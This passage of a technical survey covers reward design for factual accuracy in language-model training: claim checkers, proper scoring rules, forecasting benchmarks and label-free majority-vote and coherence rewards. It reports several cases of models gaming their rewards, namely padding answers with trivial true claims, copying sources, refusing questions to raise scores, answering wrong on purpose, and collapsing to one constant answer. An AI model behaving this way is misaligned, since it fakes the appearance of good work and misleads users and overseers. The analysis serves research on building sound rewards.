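Padding can consist entirely of true statements, so a grader can judge every claim correctly and still reward a useless answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, note that repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would earn a perfect score for precision. They found that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive statements easily scored above 80% without conveying substantial knowledge. Their filter keeps only one of any two claims when one implies the other, and gives more weight to claims that would surprise someone who knew only that the subject was, say, a famous person. This removes most of the benefit of padding, but the filter can still give weight to surprising facts that are irrelevant.

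Models that answer from retrieved documents have another shortcut. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of sentences that the documents support. If a model copies a share ρ of its sentences, and the documents support a share *c* of copied sentences and *a* of those it writes itself, then

reward = a + ρ(c − a)

Copied sentences nearly always have support, so their support rate, *c*, is higher than *a*, the rate for sentences the model writes itself. If *c* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.80, copying 70% of the answer raises the reward from 0.80 to 0.905, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

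With this reward, GRPO increased the copied share of a nine-billion-parameter model's text from 39% to 73% and shortened its answers from 74 words to 14. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, while the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. A penalty for drifting from the starting model stopped the increase in copying, but refusals rose from 6% to 15%. When the researchers penalised copying directly, the model declined to answer 64.5% of questions.

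The fix by Pham and colleagues gives credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that add information beyond the question, and that the documents support. It also compares each sentence with all the others in the GRPO group, so a copied sentence no longer benefits from being in a good answer. In tests with four models and five sets of questions, the median error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Even so, two AI judges rated the resulting answers about equal overall to the original models' answers.

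### Five methods on one benchmark

Published gains are hard to compare because each method uses its own model, data and grader. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods, first in their original settings and then on a common model, but could not fully reproduce any of them.

| Method | What training rewards | Result in the original setting |
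|---|---|---|
| FLAME | A high share of supported claims, for questions about facts | Factuality gain reproduced; win rate against ordinary training was 37.7%, not the published 51.2% |
| FactAlign | Answers with a high F1 at 100, and individual supported sentences | The released model gained 2.7 points; a retrained one lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | Correct answers (+2) and refusals (+1) over wrong answers (−1), plus format and supported reasoning | Score on SimpleQA rose as published, but through refusals |
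| FactGRPO | The formula of Chen and colleagues | Precision rose by 1 to 3 points, not about 20, after a tenth of the training |
| FAITH | Answers and refusals that fit an estimate of what the model knows | Gained 0.3 points on average, not 1.2, and never refused |

For the common benchmark, the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with each method. They tested each resulting model on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, all of TruthfulQA, 495 biography requests and 253 general factual requests. No method was significantly better than the untrained model overall. On TruthfulQA, FAITH lowered accuracy by about 25 points and FactGRPO lowered it by 18.

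Amatya and colleagues name two exceptions, both on biographies after they filtered out irrelevant claims. FAITH had significantly higher precision, but only because it had learned to answer in a few words, averaging 0.4 supported claims per biography. FactGRPO's F1 was higher by 0.017, but this gain was no longer significant when K rose from 20 to 23.

The researchers found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one version of the model wrote that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the reward's first term. The reward rose with the number of such claims, which created an incentive to pad. But the other methods that produced long answers resulted in padding in at least as many biographies, up to 46%, so the 36% does not show that FactGRPO's reward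 caused the padding.

For every model that answered at length, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general requests. FactGRPO's precision fell the least on biographies and the most on general requests. These drops are upper limits, because human checkers agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

KnowRL leads models to refuse because its scoring gives refusing a higher expected score than answering whenever the model's chance of being right is below two thirds. In four of the reproduction's training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of the time. These runs used the learning rate in the released code or skipped the preliminary training that the paper prescribes. In a run that followed the paper on both points, the model refused only 0.2% of the time.

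The released KnowRL model refused 93% of SimpleQA questions, up from 10% before training. Its published score counts only attempted questions, so it rose from 2.0% to 5.7% even though the number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.

### How much the grader matters

The choice of grader often affected the results more than the choice of training method. When a different AI model regraded the TruthfulQA answers, up to a third of the verdicts changed, although the large losses of FactGRPO and FAITH remained. Changing K shifted the F1 of identical answers by more than 0.1. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced the same list of claims less than half the time.

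Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. The article supported two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. By contrast, *FactAlign* (2024) reported that replacing Google with a Wikipedia search made very little difference. The results may differ because a search across Wikipedia covers far more than one person's article.

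Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted but only 65% of its rejections. VeriScore therefore probably underestimates precision, and a model trained on it would lose reward for many adequately supported claims.

The reproduction is strong evidence that the published gains depend on their settings, but weaker evidence that the methods cannot work. For the common benchmark, the researchers trained one small model once with each method, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Training was often shorter than in the original papers, and FactGRPO had 400 steps instead of about 3,700. Some original components were unavailable, so they used substitutes. They contacted the teams behind all five methods, but only the FAITH team had replied by the time of writing. That team supplied data for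 a missing final stage and confirmed that it had lost one of the stage's configuration files.

### Rewarding consistency with evidence

Another approach scores whether a model's reasoning follows from the evidence it was given, without listing individual claims. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. For each source, such as a scan report or a retrieved document, the support score is the probability that the source implies the reasoning minus the probability that it contradicts it. The support score furthest from zero is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and becomes the grounding score. The reward gives the grounding score a weight of 2, and a correct answer and a valid format a weight of 1 each.

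The researchers tested the method on heart diagnoses for intensive-care patients and on questions from the American bar exam. A three-billion-parameter model's diagnostic score rose from 37.0 to 54.5, and the share of its diagnoses that were correct and well supported rose from 32% to 62%. On the bar exam, an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy hardly changed, but the share of its correct answers that had strong support rose from 33% to 68%.

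Most of the improvement in diagnosis came from the answer key. Without the grounding reward, the small model reached a slightly higher diagnostic score, 57.5, but its average grounding score was 56 instead of 77. Grounding also improved after training when a second, independent model scored it, but the gains were smaller.

With these weights, a wrong diagnosis that the records fully support earns 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 points, while a correct one that they appear to contradict earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Because only the most extreme score counts, one source scoring +0.9 also outweighs two scoring −0.8. Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not check the evidence itself, so an outdated guideline could produce a well-supported wrong answer.

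### What claim checks miss

An answer can contain only true, relevant claims and still omit important facts. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession but never explains how she became queen. Recall at K doesn't catch this, because any other supported claim counts equally towards the target. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training. Such a list could expose omissions, but only of facts its compilers thought to include.

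Selection can also mislead. *RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading messages, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence and context warrant. A summary of a drug trial could report every benefit accurately and omit the side effects. A claim-by-claim grader would give it full marks, but would lower its score if the model added a side effect that the search failed to confirm.

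The order of true claims can imply something false. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) builds test cases by splitting a text into events, shuffling them and having a language model describe them as if they had happened in the new order. Suppose a company recalled a heater after a fire. "The company recalled the heater. A fire then broke out" suggests that the recall failed or came too late. If the grader extracts only "the company recalled the heater" and "a fire broke out", it will find support for both.

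Finally, the evidence may be wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article whose table listed one award for a film while its text claimed several, citing a news story that did not support that number. A model that repeated the text could earn credit for a false claim. If the article had contained only the error, a model that gave the correct number would have lost credit.

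## Stated probabilities and events that later resolve

Claim checkers sort claims into supported and unsupported. This works badly when the evidence is mixed or the question is about the future, because a truthful answer is then a probability. A single outcome can't prove "a 70% chance of rain" right or wrong, since the forecast allows for both rain and a dry day. But a grader can still compare the stated probability with what happened, and some formulas give the best average score to a forecaster who reports how often such events happen, given the information available.

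### Proper scoring rules

Let q be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common scores, for which lower is better, are:

Brier score = (q − y)²

logarithmic score = −ln q if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it does not

If the true chance is p, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected score, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper. The logarithmic score is also proper. The slope of its expected value is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is again at q = p.

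The absolute error, |q − y|, is not proper, although it looks just as reasonable. The table gives the expected scores when the true chance is 0.7.

| Stated probability | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the best report is 1. A model trained on it would learn to round every probability to 0 or 1.

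### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. This does not require knowing much. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.21. Suppose a second forecaster says 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and it rains exactly that often. She is also calibrated, but her score is 0.17, because her forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones. The difference of 0.04 is her resolution. In general,

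Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b)

where b is the base rate, the overall share of events that happen. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares language models with a constant base-rate forecast for this reason, since such a forecast can score well when most events turn out the same way.

Models can also state a probability that their own answer is correct. Without special training, these probabilities tend to be too high. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that the models' ratings of how much effort a task took often predicted errors better than their stated confidence did.

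### Rewarding correct answers and accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q, with the reward

y − (q − y)²

where y is now 1 if the answer is correct. For an answer with a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

An honest report of q = p therefore scores p² on average. If one answer has a 70% chance of being correct and another has a 40% chance, the first scores 0.49 on average and the second 0.16. The model does best by choosing the more likely answer and reporting its probability honestly.

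As in the method of Che and colleagues, the point for correctness keeps deliberate errors from scoring higher than honest answers. With the Brier term alone, an honest answer with a 70% chance of being correct averages −0.21, while a deliberately wrong one given with zero confidence scores 0. The logarithmic score has the same problem on hard questions even with the point for correctness, because an honest answer averages less than 0 if its chance of being correct is below about 65%.

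The combined reward of Damani and colleagues is related to the abstention thresholds used for short factual questions. Suppose a system withholds any answer whose confidence is below t, and otherwise earns 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the combined reward is exactly twice the average of this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Training on this reward prepares a model for users with very different tolerances for error.

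Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require two passages of text to answer, often with one or both missing. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. The last two columns are averages over six unrelated sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
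|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions while barely reducing accuracy. On unfamiliar questions the error was still 0.21, which is large for anyone who relies on the stated confidence. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

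In a follow-up study, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to fail on purpose. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with several rewards and measured its accuracy.

| Reward | Easy factual questions | Hard factual questions | Easy mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
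| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier term | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the weight on the Brier term is doubled, a deliberate error earns more reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being correct is below one half. Accuracy on the factual questions fell most on the hard ones. In mathematics the model gave up on easy problems too, sometimes answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score at about a fifth of its usual weight, deliberate errors earn more reward only when the model has almost no chance of being right, and accuracy stayed near normal.

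### Training on events that later resolve

Forecasting questions can supply a truth signal without an answer key, because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they gave a 14-billion-parameter model the headlines available by a chosen date before the outcome. The reward was the negative Brier score. Their best system, which combined seven forecasts and had also trained on machine-written questions, had a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

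The standard version of GRPO made the model overconfident. The model put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, that share fell to 8%.

For example, suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and a model's group of two attempts gives forecasts of 0.9 and 1. The bolder forecast scores better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't. The honest forecast of 0.9 therefore scores better on average, since 0.1 × 0.19 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. But dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the better-scoring forecast an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whether the difference was 0.01 or 0.19. The bolder forecast then gets +1 nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards certainty, and the rescaled scoring rule is no longer proper.

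Training with different proper rules can also produce different forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model with five such rules. On 965 new questions, the versions trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores both reached a Brier score of about 0.165, down from 0.186 before training. Because 28.5% of the events happened, always answering 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The logarithmic version was better calibrated, with an error of 0.043 against 0.057, while the Brier version was better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. These differences are small and come mostly from single training runs. The researchers also limited probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid infinite penalties. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, notes that a logarithmic score with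 such a floor is no longer exactly proper.

Newer systems also learn to look for evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search the web, with filters to exclude anything published after the forecast date. On 265 questions, its Brier score was 0.254 (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, for about 5% of the cost. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the result is better evidence that the model is cheap than that it forecasts well.

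### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a public test that uses only questions whose outcome nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted. Half of the questions in each round come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and half from data series such as share prices. When the test began, *ForecastBench* (2024) reported that expert human forecasters clearly beat the best language model.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions for the first time, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So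 Fast* objected that this compares improving machines with human forecasts that have not been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Forecasters on the market questions also see a recent market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that repeating that price would have earned 70.9 on the benchmark's index in August, where higher is better. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi AI's system scored 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 earned by always answering 50%. A reward based on such questions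 would mostly teach a model to copy the market price.

The gap between AI systems and people was similar in another contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to be significant. The forecasters' lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems and the best people are now about equal.

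### What resolved events leave out

The main drawback of judging predictions by real outcomes is the delay. *FutureWorld* (2026) stores a model's predictions about open questions and updates the model once the outcomes are known. This is practical for next week's election but too slow for the effects of a school reform on pupils' careers.

Most developers avoid waiting for outcomes by using past events, but the answers can leak through the model's training text or a news article with the wrong date. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. A question like "Will the minister resign before December?" can resolve in June only if the answer is yes, so a set of questions that had resolved by June would contain too many yeses. For their 2025 test, Turtel and colleagues kept only questions originally due to close by the time they built the test, and used another model to flag suspicious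 articles. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends also testing models on questions that were still open during training.

Brier scores also depend on how difficult the questions are, so scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, according to Dominus. A developer could improve a model's average score by adding questions whose answers are nearly certain.

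Someone must also decide how each event resolved. One question in the 2026 comparison by Turtel and colleagues was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by a certain date. A "yes" required a written agreement signed by both governments, so an informal truce that stopped the fighting would have counted as "no". The researchers dropped events they could not resolve unambiguously, which makes the labels cleaner but gives the model no practice on disputed cases.

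Forecasts can change the events they predict. Suppose a trusted model gives a probability q that a bank will fail, and worried customers then make the true chance of failure 0.1 + 0.8q. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecast of 1 raises the chance of failure to 0.9 and a forecast of 0 lowers it to 0.1, but both have an expected score of 0.1. The Brier score therefore rewards either extreme over the accurate forecast, and rewards both extremes equally even though one makes the bank far more likely to fail. This problem can arise when a model is trained on live forecasts that people act on, but not when it is trained on past events, which its predictions cannot alter.

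Many claims never resolve. For example, no future event will settle what caused a past war. Conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, have a similar problem, because we see only what follows the result that occurs. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasts among the problems that remain open now that AI does so well on ordinary questions.

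### Coherence across related forecasts

Some errors in stated probabilities can be detected before any event resolves. If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities must add up to 1. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) asked four models which type of company would have the largest American AI flotation of 2026, showing each model only one of four options: infrastructure, model developers, applications or other. Their probabilities added up to 2.50. Someone who trusted these numbers would pay $2.50 for four tickets, one for each outcome, and get back only $1.

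The simplest correction is to subtract the excess evenly, which here means taking 1.50/4 = 0.375 from each probability, as long as none becomes negative. Because the true probabilities also add up to 1, this always moves the set of forecasts closer to them overall, though an individual forecast can get worse.

In larger tests, Kotawala adjusted each model's probabilities to add up to 1, then took the probability of each outcome from a randomly chosen model. The combined forecasts were incoherent 94% of the time. With stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the figure was 98%, but the average size of the error fell by 39%. Showing each model the other outcomes and the other models' numbers only reduced the error, whereas the arithmetic repair removed it completely and improved the stronger models' Brier score by 0.012.

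A single model can make the same mistake. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidence in competing answers often added up to more than 1 on unfamiliar topics, even after calibration training.

A coherence check can prove that at least one forecast in a set is wrong, but not which one. A forecaster who knows nothing about the industry can pass it by giving each of the four company types a 25% chance. Some researchers still use coherence to train models without labels.

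### Bengio's Scientist AI

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI that would estimate whether statements are true, instead of predicting what people say. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a salesman said a car was reliable, the system would treat the fact that he said it as data. Possible explanations would include that the car is reliable and that he wants to sell it.

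For example, suppose half of a dealer's cars are reliable, and the salesman calls a car reliable 90% of the time when it is and 60% of the time when it isn't. A system that predicts his words should expect him to call a car reliable 75% of the time. A system that estimates the truth should give a car he calls reliable a 0.45/0.75 = 60% chance of being reliable.

Bengio and colleagues want the system to have no goals of its own. Developers could use it to advise scientists, or to block another AI's action when the estimated chance of harm is too high. Critics doubt that it would stay passive, because a user could ask which action is most likely to achieve some goal and have a simple program carry out the answer. Companies also have commercial reasons to build systems that act.

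A more basic difficulty is that theories with different truth estimates can fit the same record of statements equally well. In the example, a theory in which the salesman praises 60% of reliable cars and 90% of unreliable ones also predicts that he will praise 75% of all cars, but it implies that a car he praises has only a 40% chance of being reliable. To choose between the theories, the system needs other evidence, such as repair records, or a reasonable assumption about salesmen.

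Adding some claims that people have checked would help but may not be enough, because a model can fit the checkers' labels by reporting either what is true or what a human checker would believe. The two strategies give different answers only where the checkers are wrong, and in those cases the labels match the second. The Alignment Research Center described this problem in 2021 as "eliciting latent knowledge".

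## Agreement and internal signals used in place of known answers

A developer can keep human checkers' mistakes out of training by using no labels. The reward then has to come from the model, for example from agreement among its answers or from activity inside its network.

### Majority voting

The simplest method asks a model the same question many times, treats its most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that gave it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model makes five independent attempts, each with a 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least three are right is

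10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each attempt has only a 40% chance of being correct, the same formula gives 32%. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, and the effect grows with more attempts. With 101 attempts, the two figures become about 98% and 2%. If a model shares a common misconception, the voted label will therefore nearly always be wrong, and training will reinforce the error.

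Voting works better when wrong answers differ from each other. A right answer that appears in a fifth of the attempts can still win if no wrong answer appears as often.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the vote as a reward for GRPO. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions without seeing the answers. A seven-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a school competition. On MATH-500, a broader set of problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to the result of training on the true answers. On graduate-level science questions it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

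The voted answer was initially right for only 37% of AIME questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most differed from the voted answer and correctly received no reward. Zuo and colleagues consider this a main reason the method works.

However, training can push the model towards a wrong answer even when reward accuracy is high. Suppose that out of 32 attempts, five share a wrong answer, three are right and the other 24 are all wrong in different ways. The vote gives the five a reward of 1 and the rest 0, so 24 of the 32 rewards (75%) are correct. But the group's mean reward is 0.16, so GRPO gives the shared wrong answer an advantage of +0.84 and every other answer, including the right one, an advantage of −0.16.

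### Early gains and later collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward for longer training runs. On two of the three training sets, the best results matched those from training on true answers. On the third, a challenging set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

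A model that answers "7" to everything always agrees with itself, so this behaviour is optimal under a reward for self-agreement. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of questions with known answers to find when accuracy peaks, but this needs some of the labels that the method was meant to avoid.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe the process mathematically. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current model. If training continued on the same votes until it reached the best possible policy, the new probability would be

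p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, three such updates would raise p from 40% to 93%. A real training step also raises p, but by less than one of these updates. The paper proves that, whether or not the majority answer is true, p approaches 1 if that answer never changes and every step raises its probability.

Their experiments mostly fit this account. When they trained a small model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence, only three of its default answers switched between right and wrong. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its original answer.

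But the majority can change when a model trains on many questions together, because learning on one affects the others. In one run by Zuo and colleagues, average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the original majority vote's accuracy, which could not have happened if every majority had stayed the same. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on any one of six problems, with rewards that mostly favoured wrong answers, even taught the model to solve two problems it had not trained on. They conclude that strengthening a model's existing preferences helps on questions where its confidence is a good guide to correctness.

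A comparison of five rewards based on agreement or confidence found that nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, since each extra token lowers the total. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Training on small sets of questions avoided collapse, so these rewards are safer for adapting a model to a narrow task than for improving it indefinitely.

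Several proposals try to make the votes more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a voted label only when the consensus is strong, which removes noisy labels but not shared misconceptions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds checks with outside tools, which can correct a popular false answer where a suitable tool exists. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) noted that the field still lacked a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

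### Confident but wrong search agents

An agent that searches for information can reach a false consensus in another way, because several attempts may find the same misleading page. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, call such a consensus a "confident-but-wrong" mode. Their method groups answers with the same meaning and gives each group a weight proportional to

m × exp(ηr)

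Here m is the group's share of the attempts, and r, between 0 and 1, is a separate model's estimate of how strongly the retrieved text supports the answer. The constant η determines how much the evidence counts. The agent earns more for steps that make a high-weight answer more likely. A minority answer outweighs the majority answer only if its lead in r is greater than

(1/η) × ln(m_majority/m_minority)

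Hu and colleagues used four attempts per question and set η to 1. If two attempts agree on a wrong answer and one is right, the right answer needs a lead of ln 2 (0.69). If three agree on a wrong answer, the right one needs a lead of ln 3 (1.10), which is impossible because r cannot exceed 1. With these settings, the evidence can overturn only narrow majorities, and it may favour the wrong answer if the retrieved pages do.

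An eight-billion-parameter agent trained this way answered an average of 38.8% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, the same as GRPO with true answers and slightly more than majority voting (37.4%). For a smaller agent, removing the evidence weighting lowered the average from 36.0% to 34.7%. The weighting seems to help a little, but the researchers do not report how often it overturned a wrong majority.

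### Answers that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation, which looks for answers that fit together across many questions, whereas voting compares answers to a single question. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, such as "true" or "false" for a set of claims, and keeps revising them to increase their mutual predictability, meaning how well a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. It also removes logical contradictions. On several benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on the correct labels.

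The method can find only patterns that the pretrained model already represents strongly. When Wen and colleagues invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method could not recover it.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of answers a₁ to aₙ as joint predictability:

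coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Each term measures how well a prior model P predicts an answer from the ones before it. If the order of the questions does not matter, which is only approximately true of language models, the sum is the log probability of the whole set of answers. To find coherent sets, the researchers repeatedly pick a question and have the model answer it again given its answers to the others. A simple form of debate, in which two opposing arguments are rewritten in response to each other, is the same procedure with two questions.

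Their main theorem covers a case in which the developer also has N labelled questions. The developer chooses the set of answers with the highest accuracy on these, minus a penalty that grows as the set becomes less probable under P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen set is at least

A − √(2 log₂(1/δ)/N) + √((2 + o(1))/(N log₂(1/δ))) × (H(Q) − KL(Q‖P))

Q is the distribution that generates the correct answers, or a sharper or flatter version of it. A is the average accuracy of answers drawn from Q, H(Q) measures how varied they are, and KL(Q‖P) measures how badly P approximates Q. The o(1) term becomes negligible in the limit. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the prior is closest to the process that generates the data, and Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available.

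The theorem also requires δ to be so small that log₂(1/δ) far exceeds the number of bits needed to describe the answers under P, which makes the guarantee weak. If the answers take 100 bits to describe, log₂(1/δ) might have to be 1,000. With 1,000 labels, the second term is then −1.41, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100,000 labels, it is −0.14.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a method that maximises a lower bound is not necessarily the best in practice. They conjecture, with only an informal argument, that maximising coherence without a separate term for labelled accuracy can give equivalent results.

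They describe their experiments as preliminary. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to mathematics problems and, when asked, incorrect but convincing ones. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read each solution separately. But the honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how much related solutions helped predict each other.

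In another experiment, a one-billion-parameter model revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems over 40 rounds. Its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires the true answers. On separate questions, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%.

A third experiment shows that coherence can increase without any gain in truth. Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answer 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis opened with "A sacred invitation". They say they picked a setup in which this effect was especially clear.

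### When the most coherent answers are false

Suppose we ask a model whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and whether people worried about arthritis should stop doing it. It assigns a probability of 0.45 to "yes" for both, 0.35 to "no" for both, and 0.10 to each mixed pair. The coherence of the false pair ("yes" to both) is log₂ 0.45 = −1.15, and that of the true pair is log₂ 0.35 = −1.51. The false pair scores higher because the misconception is common and the two answers support each other.

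Qiu and colleagues say the method works only if the truth is more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from the prior. In this example the average is −1.71, so the true pair meets the condition, but another pair still scores higher. Beating the average is therefore not enough when the developer relies on coherence alone.

Adding a related question may not help either. Suppose the model also answers whether studies find more arthritis among people who crack their knuckles. After two yeses it says "yes" 80% of the time, and after two noes it says "no" 90% of the time. The false set now has a probability of 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the true set 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315. But if the developer looks up the studies and fixes the third answer as "no", the probability of two yeses followed by that answer is only 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, so the true set becomes the more probable one.

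Qiu and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that pretraining already provides much evidence, which makes most false belief systems less coherent. This is plausible for errors that conflict with many well-documented facts, but less so for misconceptions that appear in the training text more often than their corrections. The researchers also leave open whether the evidence is always enough to determine a single set of answers.

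### Peer prediction and the Martingale score

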